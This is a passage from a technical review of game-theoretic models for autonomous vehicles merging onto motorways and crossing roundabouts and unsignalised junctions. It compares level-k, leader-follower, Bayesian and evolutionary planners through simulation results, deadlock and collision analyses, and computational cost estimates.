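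In further simulations, the mainline car could respond. Yoo and Langari measured how far it moved sideways to get out of the way and how much distance it lost by slowing down. For example, a car that drops from 22 to 18 m/s for 3 seconds loses 12 m.

When H was very cautious, a normally assertive M disturbed the traffic least. A very cautious or very aggressive M disturbed it much more, because H slowed down considerably. An aggressive H lost little speed but sometimes changed lanes. A timid AV might therefore delay the cars behind H as well as itself, but Yoo and Langari did not simulate dense traffic.

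### When M has to work out who will yield

The Michigan controller of Liu and colleagues (2021) infers whether each mainline car leads or follows, starting from even odds, rather than assuming that M leads. At every step it compares 162 possible paths for M, some of which start a lane change and then abandon it. For each of up to three mainline cars, it predicts a response from 81 speed profiles. It models each car's interaction with M as a separate two-player game and adds up the results.

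Liu and colleagues first tested the controller against three cars that followed the same leader–follower model. When all three were leaders, M slowed after about a second and merged behind them. When only the first was a leader, M merged between the first and second cars. When only the third was a follower, M merged between the second and third. When all three were followers, M sped up and merged ahead of them.

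In the second test, the mainline cars used the **intelligent driver model**, a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car in front and how fast that gap is closing. Yielding cars followed M, and the others followed the car ahead. M again found the right gaps. In one run, no driver intended to yield, and all of them kept a gap of 1.5 seconds. The controller judged the second car to be a probable follower and merged in front of it. The merge succeeded, but the controller had mistaken a large following distance for a willingness to yield.

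The third test used recordings of the morning rush on US-101. The controller took the place of the merging driver in 198 recorded merges while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. It succeeded in 193 cases (97.5%), ran out of lane in four and collided in one. In one merge, it tried to get ahead of a truck, then slowed and merged behind it, as the real driver had done.

This success rate is hard to interpret because the recorded cars could not respond to M. M sometimes benefited from gaps that mainline drivers had opened for the original merging car. But M could not get any driver to make room for it, which is the response the game model is meant to predict.

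The controller's cap on the probability of an unsafe outcome affects the decision to merge more than the end of the ramp does. These tests set the cap at 10%, so in the merge game M would need to be 90% sure that H will yield before merging, however large the penalty for waiting has become. This fits Liu and colleagues' explanation that the controller failed either because it never became confident enough about the other drivers' intentions or because the traffic left no safe gap.

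### Learning to merge against lower levels

Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, trained merging policies by trial and error, using level-k reasoning to choose the other drivers they trained against. In their city traffic jam, a stopped car blocks M's lane, so M faces the same problem as on a ramp. The gaps between cars range from 1 to 6 m.

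The level-0 drivers follow hand-written rules. When a merging car comes close enough, each yields with its own fixed probability, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A level-1 driver learns to change lanes among level-0 drivers, a level-2 driver learns to stay in lane among drivers of levels 0 and 1, a level-3 driver learns to merge among levels 0 to 2, and so on. Each driver practises against a mixture of all lower levels, as in a cognitive hierarchy. Because odd levels learn to merge and even levels learn to hold their lane, the level no longer indicates a cautious or aggressive style.

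In the merge game, a level-0 driver yields half the time on average, so a level-1 driver in M's position should hold a belief of 0.5 that the other driver will yield. With that belief, M should learn, roughly, to wait at first and go once the penalty for waiting passes 4.5.

Bouton and colleagues tested each policy in 500 simulations against each mix of opponents, with 50 cars on the road. All three merging policies (levels 1, 3 and 5) succeeded more than 90% of the time. Levels 3 and 5 performed better than level 1 against opponents not included in their training, but level 5 was hardly better than level 3. This is consistent with the laboratory finding that people seldom reason more than three steps.

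Every learned policy collided in more than 2% of runs. This may be partly because the reward subtracts 1 point for a collision and adds 1 point for getting past the stopped car. Based on these two terms alone, M should try to merge whenever its chance of success is above 50%, compared with 80% in the original merge game. Bouton and colleagues suggest refining the reward and adding an emergency brake.

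### Merging models since 2025

Some recent work drops the assumption that drivers calculate an equilibrium at all. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving*, from 2025, borrows a model from biology in which strategies that do better than average become more common. In the merge game, let $x$ be the share of merging drivers who go and $y$ the share of mainline drivers who yield. These shares change according to the **replicator equations**:

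$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(15y - 12 + c), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = y(1-y)(15x - 3).$$

The terms in the second pair of brackets are how much better going is than waiting, and how much better yielding is than keeping speed. A strategy pair is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. Both Go/Yield and Wait/Keep are stable here, so evolution doesn't determine which one arises either. The mixed equilibrium is unstable because if a few more drivers yield, more drivers go, which leads still more to yield.

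The end of the ramp makes it easier for drivers to reach Go/Yield, where the merging driver goes and the mainline driver yields. If a fifth of merging drivers go, the population moves towards Go/Yield when more than 80% of mainline drivers yield. This threshold falls to 40% when the penalty for waiting is 6.

In the published model, the payoffs combine travel time, the acceleration each car needs and a penalty if the two drivers' decisions conflict. A weight between 0 and 1 represents how strongly H prefers speed to comfort. The program starts with a weight of 0.5, makes a move and compares H's reaction with its prediction. If H accelerates when it was predicted to yield, the program raises its estimate of H's aggressiveness. The model assumes H's driving style stays the same throughout.

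The simulated mainline had five cars travelling at 10 m/s, about 26 m apart on average, or roughly 39 cars per kilometre. They followed the intelligent driver model, with average time gaps of 1 second for aggressive drivers and 2 seconds for conservative ones. When the third car was aggressive, the merging car accelerated at about 2 seconds, the third car sped up half a second later instead of yielding, and the merging car dropped back to merge ahead of a more conservative driver. When the third car was conservative, the merging car merged ahead of it. When all five were aggressive, the merging car kept slowing down until it could merge.

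The comparison with three other planners used the first of these settings and covered 100 runs. One planner uses a Nash equilibrium, another a Stackelberg equilibrium, and the third a potential game, in which a single function tracks how every driver's payoff changes. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as a jolt.

| Planner | Runs with a collision | Average time to collision | Average jerk |
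|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.31 m/s³ |
| Stackelberg | 1% | 5.85 s | 0.31 m/s³ |
| Potential game | 6% | 5.45 s | 0.42 m/s³ |
| Evolutionary | 0% | 6.22 s | 0.25 m/s³ |

The evolutionary planner gave the other cars the smoothest ride and the most time to react. The collision figures don't show a clear difference between it and the first two planners, since one crash in 100 runs could easily be chance. The comparison used only one traffic setting and did not include a level-k planner.

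The Nash planner in this comparison comes from *An Efficient Game-Theoretic Planner for Automated Lane Merging with Multi-Modal Behavior Understanding*, a 2023 paper by Zhang, Han and Grammatico. The planner treats the surrounding cars as a single opponent that either asserts its priority or yields. To simulate how H reacts to M, it places a virtual copy of M in H's lane and makes the copy seem further away the further M is to the side. When the parameter $\beta$ is 2, M seems twice as far away if it is half a lane to the side and four times as far if it is a full lane to the side. M can therefore make H slow down by drifting towards the line. A higher $\beta$ represents a less cooperative H.

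Zhang and colleagues pick the equilibrium with the lowest total cost. This rule gave a tie in the original merge game, but any waiting cost $c$ breaks the tie because Go/Yield is still worth 6 in total, while Wait/Keep is worth only $6 - c$. The rule therefore always lets M go first, even at the start of the ramp, where H has little reason to expect it.

*Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning-Based Behavior-Aware Merging in Mixed Traffic* (2026) uses different games for different pairs of vehicles. An AV and an HDV play a leader–follower game, while two AVs or two HDVs play a cooperative Nash game. The programs learn to play both games by trial and error in a simulator that covers four kinds of interaction. Two AVs could plausibly run compatible software and agree on an equilibrium, which two human drivers can't do as easily.

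Most of these results come from simulations in which a formula controls H. One exception is *Game Theoretic Merging Behavior Control for Autonomous Vehicle at Highway On-Ramp*, whose controller also estimates H's driving style and was tested with a person in the loop.

### Where the predictions agree and where they differ

All three families of models predict that M will merge earlier, or further forward, if H is cautious, and will drop back if H closes the gap. The Michigan controller, the evolutionary planner and the Bayesian planner of Huang and colleagues all did this.

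However, a driver who ignores game theory might do the same. Under a simple rule such as the Gipps model, M could also merge earlier in front of cautious drivers, because they leave longer gaps, and would stop trying when the gap closes. The models are easier to tell apart when there is no safe gap yet and M has to decide whether to make H open one. The next table shows how large the penalty for waiting must become in the merge game before M goes.

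| How M reasons | M goes once waiting costs more than |
|---|---|
| M leads | 0 (M goes at once) |
| H leads | 12 |
| M is level 1 and expects H to keep speed | 12 |
| M is level 2 and expects H to yield | 0 (M goes at once) |
| M is level 2 in a cognitive hierarchy that averages 1.5 steps | 3 |
| M believes H will yield with probability 0.6 | 3 |
| The same belief, with a 10% limit on unsafe outcomes | never, unless the belief rises |

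If M is a leader or a level-2 driver, it pushes in at the start of the ramp. If M is a follower or a level-1 driver, it waits until stopping is worse than a crash. Only drivers who are unsure about H change their minds partway along the ramp, and this seems closest to how people merge. That supports giving M a belief about H's type, whether the possible types come from Stackelberg or level-k models.

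The severity of a crash doesn't affect the decision of a leader or a level-2 driver, but it does affect a driver who acts on a belief about H. With a crash payoff of −100, this driver merges only if that belief is above 0.97 at the start of the ramp, or above 0.91 when the payoff for waiting is −6. The end of the lane therefore has little effect on this driver unless H has already left enough room that merging would be uncomfortable but not dangerous.

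## What do they predict at roundabouts and intersections without signals?

Drivers entering a roundabout or crossing a junction without signals have no deadline, unlike drivers merging from a ramp. When the merge game is applied to these junctions, the penalty for waiting therefore stays at zero, so if both drivers wait, nothing pushes either to go. A model of these junctions can fail by collision or deadlock, and a change that prevents one often causes the other.

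Tian and colleagues cite US government figures that almost 40% of American crashes are related to intersections, and that almost 70% of the deaths in those crashes happen where there are no signals. Pruekprasert, Dubut and colleagues cite studies in which replacing a signalised junction with a roundabout cut injury crashes by 75%. But *Scenario Generation in Roundabouts with Adjustable Interaction Intensity* (2026) names entering drivers who fail to yield as a key factor in roundabout accidents.

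### Two cars at a roundabout

The roundabout controller that Tian and colleagues published in 2018 handles one other car. Both cars choose from the six actions and score them with the same weights, as in the later junction model. The other driver is either conservative (level 1) or aggressive (level 2), and the AV has to work out which.

Searching through every sequence of actions may take too long in a moving car, so the researchers generated random positions and speeds in advance, solved each case exactly, and trained three neural networks to reproduce the solutions. The table shows how often each network matched the exact solution on cases not used in its training.

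| What the network receives | What it returns | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Positions, headings and speeds of both cars | Whether a conservative and an aggressive driver would act differently here | 98.2% |
| The same, plus the other driver's last action | Which type that action fits | 96.7% |
| The same positions and speeds, plus the estimated type | The AV's next action | 97.4% |

The controller uses the second network only when the first predicts that the two types of driver would behave differently, because otherwise the other car's action doesn't help identify its driver's type.

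If errors were independent, a network that is right 97.4% of the time would get through an encounter of 25 decisions without a mistake only about 52% of the time. Most mistakes do no harm, because the next decision can correct them. But a mistake can also take the car into a situation its training never covered, where it makes a worse one. In later work by Tian and colleagues, a network trained by the 2018 method made an error on entering a roundabout and then failed to steer around the central island. They fixed this by letting the partly trained network drive, recording the exact answer wherever it went wrong, and training it again on those cases.

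From the same starting positions, the 2018 controller went ahead of a conservative driver but braked for an aggressive one, let that car through and then accelerated. These are the best responses in the merge game, and the AV reaches them after a short delay while it identifies the driver's type.

The controller succeeded less often against people driving by keyboard (88.6%) than against modelled drivers (93.4%). Tian and colleagues point out that the people may have driven more aggressively than they would on a road, since a crash had no consequences for them. The gap may also be due to chance. The controller failed in eight of only 70 runs with people, and one with a true success rate of 93.4% could easily fail that often.

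### Why some groups of drivers deadlock and others collide

Tian and colleagues released their junction model in 2019 and revised it in 2020. It covers a four-way junction, a T-junction and a roundabout, each with several cars. They first put three cars at each junction and varied the cars' reasoning levels.

Three level-1 cars could deadlock, as they did at the T-junction, because each driver expected the others to press on and gave way. The published weights also explain why such drivers don't start again. Driving on at 5 m/s scores about 56 points more than standing still, but a stationary car that accelerates as hard as it can gains only about 9, because it covers less than a metre in the next second. Intruding on another car's separation box loses at least 51 points. So a driver who has stopped close to another car and expects it to pull out will not move. Drivers who stop further apart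 don't foresee an intrusion within the one-second horizon, so they can set off again.

In the published runs, three level-2 cars collided at all three junctions. Each driver expects the others to brake. Because the cars can stop so quickly, that expectation stays plausible until they are very close, and by then no driver has slowed down.

When a level-2 car met two level-1 cars, they generally sorted themselves out, with the level-2 car going first, as the merge game predicts.

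Because these runs began from positions chosen to bring out failures, the researchers also ran 2,000 simulations of each setting from random positions. They followed one car in each simulation and counted a success if it neither collided nor got stuck. The success rate fell as they added cars, whatever the mix of levels. It was lowest for a level-2 car among other level-2 cars, and it was higher at the roundabout than at the other two types of junction.

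Tian and colleagues attribute the roundabout's lead to fewer traffic conflicts. Everyone circulates in the same direction, so nobody turns left across oncoming traffic, and an entering driver faces a single stream of cars from one side. The reward function has no term for right of way, so the roundabout's advantage in these results comes from its shape rather than from the rule that circulating cars have priority.

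### An adaptive controller against a simple rule

A car with a fixed level does well only if it meets the opposite kind of driver. The adaptive controller, which estimates the other drivers' levels, got through all three junctions safely, whether it faced two level-1 cars, two level-2 cars or one of each.

The researchers then compared it with a rule-based controller on a simulated part of Los Angeles with a four-way junction, a roundabout and two T-junctions. The rule-based car follows a fixed path. When any cars whose paths cross its own are within a set yielding distance, it picks the acceleration that will leave it furthest from the nearest of them a quarter of a second later. Otherwise it speeds up. A run counted as a deadlock if the AV had not crossed the area after 300 seconds.

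The adaptive controller did better overall, and its results varied less with the kind of traffic than those of cars with a fixed level. Its collisions and deadlocks both rose with the number of cars and were worst when every other driver was level 2. The researchers estimated its success at a single junction by dividing its failures equally among the four junctions. The estimate was close to the best result for fixed-level cars, which occurred when a level-1 car met level-2 traffic or a level-2 car met level-1 traffic.

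With the rule-based car, collisions rose at first as traffic grew, then fell because the car yielded so often in dense traffic that it hardly moved. Deadlocks rose sharply as a result.

The test favoured the adaptive controller. The other cars were all level 1 or level 2, the only kinds of driver it can recognise, and the rule it was compared with used an initial guess of 14 m for the yielding distance, which the researchers later found was too long.

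Each controller also failed at least once at the roundabout. The adaptive car reached the entry alongside a level-1 car on its left, and each gave way to the other. The adaptive car eventually entered, but too late to count as a success. Tian and colleagues suggest that it revise its belief in larger steps. That would shorten the standoff, but it would also make the car easier to mislead with a single tap of the brakes.

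The rule-based AV stopped inside the roundabout for a car on its right that was within 14 m but still a good way off. A level-2 driver on its left saw the large gap ahead of the AV, expected the AV to continue, and drove into it. Yielding to cars further away made the AV less predictable and, in this case, less safe.

### Choosing the yielding distance

To find a better distance, the researchers ran 2,000 simulations with 15 other cars for each distance they tried. The penalty was 10 for a collision, 5 for a deadlock and $1/(\bar v + 0.1)$ for a successful run, where $\bar v$ is the average speed in m/s. A successful run at 3 m/s adds only 0.32, so the score depends mostly on collisions and deadlocks.

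| Yielding distance | All other drivers level 1 | All level 2, or a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7.5 m | Good | Poor, with many collisions |
| 7.5 to 11 m | Worst | Worst |
| 11.5 to 13 m | Good | Good |
| Above 13 m | Many deadlocks | Many deadlocks |

A short distance makes the AV drive aggressively, which works if everyone else gives way but fails badly if they don't. A very long distance makes it yield to almost everyone, so it struggles to enter the junction.

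Tian and colleagues explain that a car between pushy and cautious can collide with both kinds of driver. The likely reason is that it switches from going to yielding late. With a distance of 9 m, the AV approaches as if it will go, and cautious drivers start to make room. It then backs off when another car comes within 9 m, perhaps when it is already in the way. Pushy and cautious cars each behave consistently enough for other drivers to plan around them.

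The range from 11.5 to 13 m is the safest choice because the AV can't know in advance what traffic it will meet, and in this range the score hardly depends on the traffic. The exact figures apply only to simulated cars with a top speed of 5 m/s. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 10 m/s would need four times as much room to stop as one at 5 m/s.

### Taking the roles from the highway code

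Level-k drivers have no notion of priority. The leader–follower model that Li and colleagues published in 2019 builds it in, by using right-of-way rules to decide who leads in each pair of cars:

1. If both cars are inside the junction, the one nearer its exit leads.
2. If at most one is inside, the one nearer to entering leads. A car already inside counts as nearer than any car still approaching.
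3. If these distances are within half a metre of each other, and the cars come from neighbouring roads, the car on the right leads.
4. If that doesn't settle it, a car going straight leads one that is turning.

If no rule applies, both drivers regard themselves as followers and act cautiously. The half-metre allowance is there because drivers can't tell which of two nearly equal distances is shorter. The rules compare distances rather than arrival times, and the program reapplies them at every step, so a driver can gain priority by getting closer to the line.

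With more than two cars, each driver plays a separate game against every other car within 30 m. Let $Q_{ij}(a)$ be what driver $i$ expects from action $a$ in the game against driver $j$. A leader assumes that the follower will play safe, and a follower assumes the worst about the leader. The driver then judges each action by its worst result across all these games and chooses

$$a_i^* = \arg\max_{a}\; \min_{j \neq i}\; Q_{ij}(a).$$

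A driver who leads every pair can therefore go, while one who follows anybody has to allow for that car. If their paths barely conflict, the follower's worst case is mild and the follower can enter at the same time as the leader. This is less rigid than making followers wait for leaders to clear the junction. The model also makes drivers courteous by ruling out any acceleration that would cause a crash at the next step if everyone else held their speed.

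### Four cars arriving together

The rules do not determine who goes first when four cars reach a four-way junction at the same moment, all going straight, because every driver is both a leader and a follower. With the payoffs of the merge game, each driver faces the following situation.

| Action | Against the car on the left (leading) | Against the car on the right (following) | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
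| Go | 4 | −10 | −10 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four drivers therefore wait.

Human drivers usually break this kind of deadlock when one of them edges forward, and Li and colleagues copy that behaviour. When every car in the conflict has stopped and none plans to move, each one moves forward slightly with probability 0.25, provided that this would be safe if the others stayed put. Once one car is more than half a metre ahead, it becomes the leader in each of its pairs and drives through. The car on its left then has no one to follow and goes next, and so on around the junction.

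In one test, eight cars arrived at the same speed and distance, two on each road. All eight stopped, one probed, and the rest crossed in clockwise order. Four cars all turning left also cleared the junction this way.

A weakness of random probing is that two cars can probe at once. If each of four cars has a 25% chance of moving in a given second, the chance that exactly one moves is 4 × 0.25 × 0.75³, or 42%. There is a 32% chance that none move and a 26% chance that two or more do. With eight cars, two or more move 63% of the time. This isn't always dangerous, because their paths may not cross. But each car checks only that its move is safe if the others stay still, so the check doesn't rule out a collision when two cars move at once.

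A lower probability would reduce the clashes but lengthen the wait. At 0.1, four cars would wait about 2.9 seconds on average before any of them moved, instead of 1.5, and the first movement would involve two or more cars 15% of the time instead of 38%. Human drivers can also use eye contact and gestures, which the model leaves out.

### How often the right-of-way model succeeds

Li and colleagues generated random junctions with three, four or five roads, put two to ten cars at each, and ran every combination 100 times. A run succeeded only if every car got through within 60 seconds without a collision. Tian and colleagues used a less strict test for their junction model, following only one car, so the two models' success rates can't be compared directly.

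At three- and four-way junctions, every run with two or four cars succeeded, as did more than 90% of runs with ten. At five-way junctions, the success rate with ten cars dropped to 84%, probably because more cars reach the entrances or meet in the middle at the same time. The researchers watched animations of the failures and found that most of the collisions were caused by cars probing simultaneously.

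With six cars at a four-way junction, 3 of 100 runs failed, compared with almost 50% for a matrix game from 2008. Drivers in the 2008 game chose only between Stop and Go, and their payoffs did not explicitly account for how the cars were moving. With only three failures, the true rate could be several times higher than 3%, but it would still be far below 50%.

Average crossing times were 10 to 15 seconds with two or four cars and 15 to 25 seconds with six to ten. The researchers match these to the second- and third-best grades (B and C) on traffic engineers' scale for rating junctions. But that scale measures delay, and these times also include the drive up to the junction and across it, so the simulated drivers hesitated less than the grades suggest. Cars got through four-way junctions fastest, perhaps because the right-of-way rules suit that layout best.

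### When obedience looks like timidity

All the cars in those runs followed the same rules. Li and colleagues also compared their model with an adaptive level-k model, which estimates other drivers' levels but ignores right of way. Three cars arrived at a four-way junction together. Car 1 came from the south and car 2 from the east, both turning left. Car 3 came from the north and was going straight. Under the rules, car 3 leads the other two and car 2 leads car 1, so they should cross in the order 3, 2, 1.

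When only car 1 followed the rules, it yielded to the other two cars. They saw it waiting, became more confident that its driver was cautious, and went ahead.

The second run reversed the models, so cars 2 and 3 followed the rules and car 1 used the level-k model. Car 3 went first, and car 2 waited for it, as the rules required. Because car 2 waited, car 1's model inferred that car 2's driver was timid, and car 1 turned in front of it. Car 2 had priority but gave way, and nobody crashed.

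Car 1 makes this mistake because its level-k model treats every driver who waits as cautious. In real traffic, a driver may instead be waiting because the law requires it, and may then expect to go next. An AV that takes such a driver for a cautious one will push in front of someone who is obeying the rules, and a less forgiving driver than car 2 might not let it. These were single runs, so they show that this error can happen but not how often.

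### Letting the more aggressive driver choose first

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Decision Making for Multiple Vehicles at Roundabout* (Pruekprasert, Dubut and colleagues, 2019) orders drivers by aggressiveness, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a driver puts on speed as opposed to safety. The most aggressive driver chooses first and the others respond in order, as in a leader–follower game with several ranks. An AV can't observe another driver's aggressiveness, so it starts by assuming 0.5. When a car doesn't move as predicted, the AV switches to the value that best explains what the car did.

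The cost function gives priority to cars already in the roundabout. It penalizes a circulating driver slightly for being near a car that is waiting to enter, and an entering driver heavily for coming within 10 m of a circulating car. If everyone nearby has stopped, each car moves with probability 0.5, unless it is waiting to enter and another car is already inside. Simultaneous moves are less dangerous here than at a crossroads because cars entering from different roads all travel in the same direction around the circle.

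No cars collided in 5,000 simulations with four to eight cars. The average time at the roundabout rose from 10.4 seconds with four cars to 15.1 seconds with eight. In runs with six cars, more aggressive groups of drivers left smaller gaps but did not get through faster.

The collision record is partly due to unrealistic brakes. The cars could brake at up to 50 m/s², about five times what an ordinary car can manage on a dry road. At that rate, a car travelling at the limit of 11 m/s stops within one quarter-second step, so a driver who misjudged another's aggressiveness could always recover. Every car also ran the same program.

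### Models since 2025

Newer models try to separate a driver's temperament from the number of reasoning steps, which older models treated as one. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A social-aware game-theoretic decision-making model for autonomous vehicle considering interaction styles*, study left turns at junctions without signals. They keep the level-k structure but add a separate parameter, derived from recorded traffic, for how a driver treats others. The AV estimates this parameter for each driver as they approach, and chooses its actions using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. In simulation, the model estimated the drivers' styles accurately and was safer than the methods it was compared with.

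*Decision Making in Urban Traffic* (Shu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner from the University of Waterloo in Canada that models all road users as players in a Nash game, with no assigned leader. Right-of-way law changes how each player scores the outcomes.

In the merge game, suppose M has priority, and a penalty representing H's respect for the law lowers H's payoff for keeping speed. If the penalty is above 3, H gets less than 1 from keeping speed even when M waits, so H prefers to yield whatever M does, and Go/Yield is the only equilibrium. If the penalty is below 3, Wait/Keep remains a second equilibrium, so mild respect for the law doesn't determine who goes first.

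The published planner gives every road user a priority number. Pedestrians and cyclists on the road get 1, and a car that must stop gets −1. Where priority is less absolute, as at a yield sign, the numbers are closer to zero, with −0.05 for the car facing the sign and 0.05 for the car on the main road. The planner then multiplies the usual penalty for changing speed or steering by 1.5 for the car facing the sign and by 0.935 for the car on the main road.

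These numbers also set the solver's initial guess, in which cars with priority accelerate slightly and cars without it slow down. Shu and colleagues do this to save computing time. But the initial guess can also decide which equilibrium a solver reaches, as it did with iterated best response in the merge game, so it probably helps steer this solver towards the outcome that follows the right-of-way rules.

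In simulation, the AV and another car approached a junction twice from the same positions at the same speeds. The AV slowed and let the other car through when it faced the yield sign, and went first when the other car faced the sign. With an earlier version of the planner, which had no traffic rules, the AV gave way even when it had priority.

The planner also controlled a full-size university shuttle bus at a two-way stop. The bus stopped at the line, waited for an oncoming car to finish its left turn and for a pedestrian to cross, and moved off. It then stayed slow to yield to pedestrians on the far side before speeding up. This shows that the planner can run on a real vehicle among real people, but it is weak evidence for the game model, because a bus that simply obeyed signs and waited for a clear road would have done much the same.

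The planner in *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) has another safeguard against a wrong answer from the game. It finds a Nash solution for the crossing, checks whether that solution is safe, and repeats the process every few milliseconds.

These methods can still perform poorly when another car is added. *Multi-Player, Multi-Strategy Quantum Game Model for Interaction-Aware Decision-Making in Automated Driving* (2026) simulates roundabouts where each car can accelerate or slow down. Traditional planners did poorly when a third car joined the first two. Models that use mathematics from quantum computing had fewer collisions and more successes, but still crashed when the other drivers behaved irrationally.

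Existing driving software also struggles at roundabouts. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, as it merged into a roundabout with circulating traffic. It collided in 8 of 120 runs. Yet based on the time left before a possible collision, the testers rated it conservative or ultra-conservative in 103 of the other 112 runs and assertive in none. All eight collisions happened in runs that began with less than 1.5 seconds to a possible collision, while every safe run began with at least 1.95 seconds.

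## How many vehicles can the models handle in real time?

A car that replans every quarter of a second has to finish each calculation within that time. In Tian and colleagues' junction model, a driver chooses one of six actions at each of the next four steps, so one car has 6⁴ = 1,296 possible plans. To compare every possible outcome when several cars interact, a planner would have to score every combination of their plans. The table is based on an assumed computing speed of a billion combinations per second.

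| Cars | Combinations of plans | Time to score them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,296 | 1.3 microseconds |
| 2 | 1.7 million | 1.7 milliseconds |
| 3 | 2.2 billion | 2.2 seconds |
| 4 | 2.8 trillion | 47 minutes |
| 10 | 1.3 × 10³¹ | 420 trillion years |

This computer could handle two cars in real time but not three. Each extra car multiplies the work by 1,296, so faster hardware helps very little. A computer a thousand times faster could handle three cars but not four.

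Planning further ahead also takes more computation. A motorway merge may require planning five seconds ahead, or 20 steps of a quarter of a second. A single car then has 6²⁰ possible plans, about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, and the computer in the table would need six weeks to score them.

### Where the work comes from

Part of the difficulty is that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players, as theorists proved in 2006, so there is probably no method that is fast for every game. That result assumes the full table of payoffs is already written down, and in traffic with more than a few cars, the table is too big to write down.

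In a leader–follower game, the leader has to find the follower's best reply, from 1,296 possible plans, to each of its own 1,296 plans. If a third car follows the second, the second car's reply depends on how the third would respond to every pair of plans, so the number of combinations of plans rises to 1,296³. Li and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that the computation grows exponentially with the number of players and that a Stackelberg equilibrium can be difficult to compute with more than three.

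Level-k models need much less computation as long as each driver's level is known, because each driver treats the others' plans as fixed. Suppose a level-2 AV meets nine other cars. It needs the level-1 plan of each, and each of those depends on the level-0 plans of all the other cars. A program that computes each level-0 plan once and stores it does ten searches at level 0, nine at level 1 and one for the AV, which together cover about 26,000 plans. A program that recalculates the lower levels whenever it needs them does 91 searches for a level-2 AV and 820 for a level-3 AV, because each added level multiplies the work by about nine. Both programs still do far less work than a search of 10³¹ plans.

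The count rises again when the AV doesn't know the other cars' levels. If five other cars could each be level 0, 1 or 2, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and with nine other cars there are 19,683. For each plan the AV considers, the adaptive level-k model that Li and colleagues used for comparison averages the AV's reward over every combination, weighted by its probability.

The AV can avoid some of this work if its beliefs about different cars are independent and its reward is a sum with one term per car. It can then average each car's term separately, which takes 15 terms instead of 243. The shortcut also works with a single penalty for hitting any car, because the chance of hitting none of them at a given moment is the product of the chances of missing each one.

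In general, no such shortcut exists for a full Bayesian game, where the other drivers also have beliefs and respond to them. A strategy must include a plan for each of a driver's types, so a driver with three types and 1,296 possible plans for each has 1,296³, or about 2.2 billion, strategies. Huang and colleagues therefore sample types at random and accept an approximate answer.

### Treating the traffic as pairs

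Li and colleagues' 2019 right-of-way model splits traffic into two-car games. With six possible actions at each of four steps, each game has 1.7 million combinations, so a car facing nine others has about 15 million to score. The computer in the table could do this in 15 milliseconds. Doubling the traffic to 20 cars roughly doubles the work for each car. For a simulator that decides for every car, the total work grows with the square of the number of cars, so it roughly quadruples.

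Li and colleagues timed their program on an ordinary desktop computer and found that the time per car rose no faster than the number of cars. At four- and five-way junctions, this time rose even more slowly as traffic increased. They suggest this was because more of the cars were outside each other's 30 m range, so the program left them out of the calculation.

The merging controller of Liu and colleagues reduces computation in a similar way. It compares 162 paths for the AV with 81 speed profiles for each of three mainline cars, or about 39,000 pairs. Considering the three cars' responses jointly would have required 86 million combinations.

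Pairwise games leave out how a third vehicle affects the other two. Suppose M plans to merge in front of H, and a truck is following H so closely that braking is worth −12 to H instead of 2. H will keep its speed, because a near miss with M is worth −10. M's game with H doesn't include the truck, so M expects H to yield and merges.

Li and colleagues recognise that a leader's forecast can be wrong because the follower also has other cars to deal with. They argue that this matters little at a junction, because a follower who would let the leader go first if only the two of them were there is unlikely to push ahead with more cars around. This is reasonable for cars waiting at a line, where stopping is nearly always safe, but less so on a motorway, where another car may be close behind. The four-way standoff in the previous section is another effect that doesn't appear when cars are considered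 two at a time, and the model needed random probing to get out of it.

### Working out the answers in advance

Another option is to do the slow calculation beforehand. Tian and colleagues did this to build a simulator for testing AVs. Their earlier motorway model had learnt its driving policies by trial and error, but urban junctions have so many possible situations that this method was too slow. Instead, as in their roundabout controller, they trained a neural network to reproduce exact level-k solutions. In traffic, the network is evaluated only once per decision, however long the original search took.

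The network chose the same action as the exact calculation in 97.8% of test cases. A second network, which reproduced the adaptive controller, matched its exact version in 98.6%. If the test cases were typical of driving, a level-k car would depart from the exact answer about once every 11 seconds. Tian and colleagues also showed a road network of 15 junctions with 30 cars, where such departures would occur two or three times per second at that rate. As at the roundabout, the next decision can correct most of these errors.

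The bigger limitation is that the network works only for the layouts it was trained on. These were one four-way junction, one T-junction and one roundabout, and a label from 1 to 3 in the network's input identifies which one the car is at. Tian and colleagues build larger road systems by joining copies of these three. Each car considers only the vehicles near it and uses the policy for the nearest junction. They suggest using a longer list of features to describe a wider range of junctions, but the network would have to be retrained to use it. Changing the payoffs would also require solving the examples again and retraining the network.

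Policies learnt by trial and error, like those of Bouton and colleagues for merging, are also quick to use on the road, but their quality is limited by the situations they were trained in.

### A coarse plan for later and a fine plan for now

To plan further ahead, *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) splits the problem into two layers. The upper layer solves a simplified game over the next 5 seconds in 0.5-second steps. The lower layer plans only the next 0.5 seconds, in 0.1-second steps, with a realistic model of how the car moves.

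The upper layer doesn't list plans. It divides the possible situations into a grid and works backwards from the end of the 5 seconds. At each step, and for each situation on the grid, the program goes through the AV's actions and calculates how likely each human reply is, with better replies more likely, as in quantal response. It stores the best action for the AV and the value of being in that situation, then uses the stored values to solve the step before. If $|S|$ is the number of situations, $|A_A|$ and $|A_H|$ the numbers of actions for the AV and the human, and $K$ the number of steps, the work is proportional to

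$$|S| \cdot |A_A| \cdot |A_H| \cdot K.$$

The number of calculations now grows only in proportion to the number of steps. For two cars with six actions each, 160,000 situations and ten steps, the program does 58 million calculations, whereas there are 3.7 × 10¹⁵ combinations of the cars' ten-step plans.

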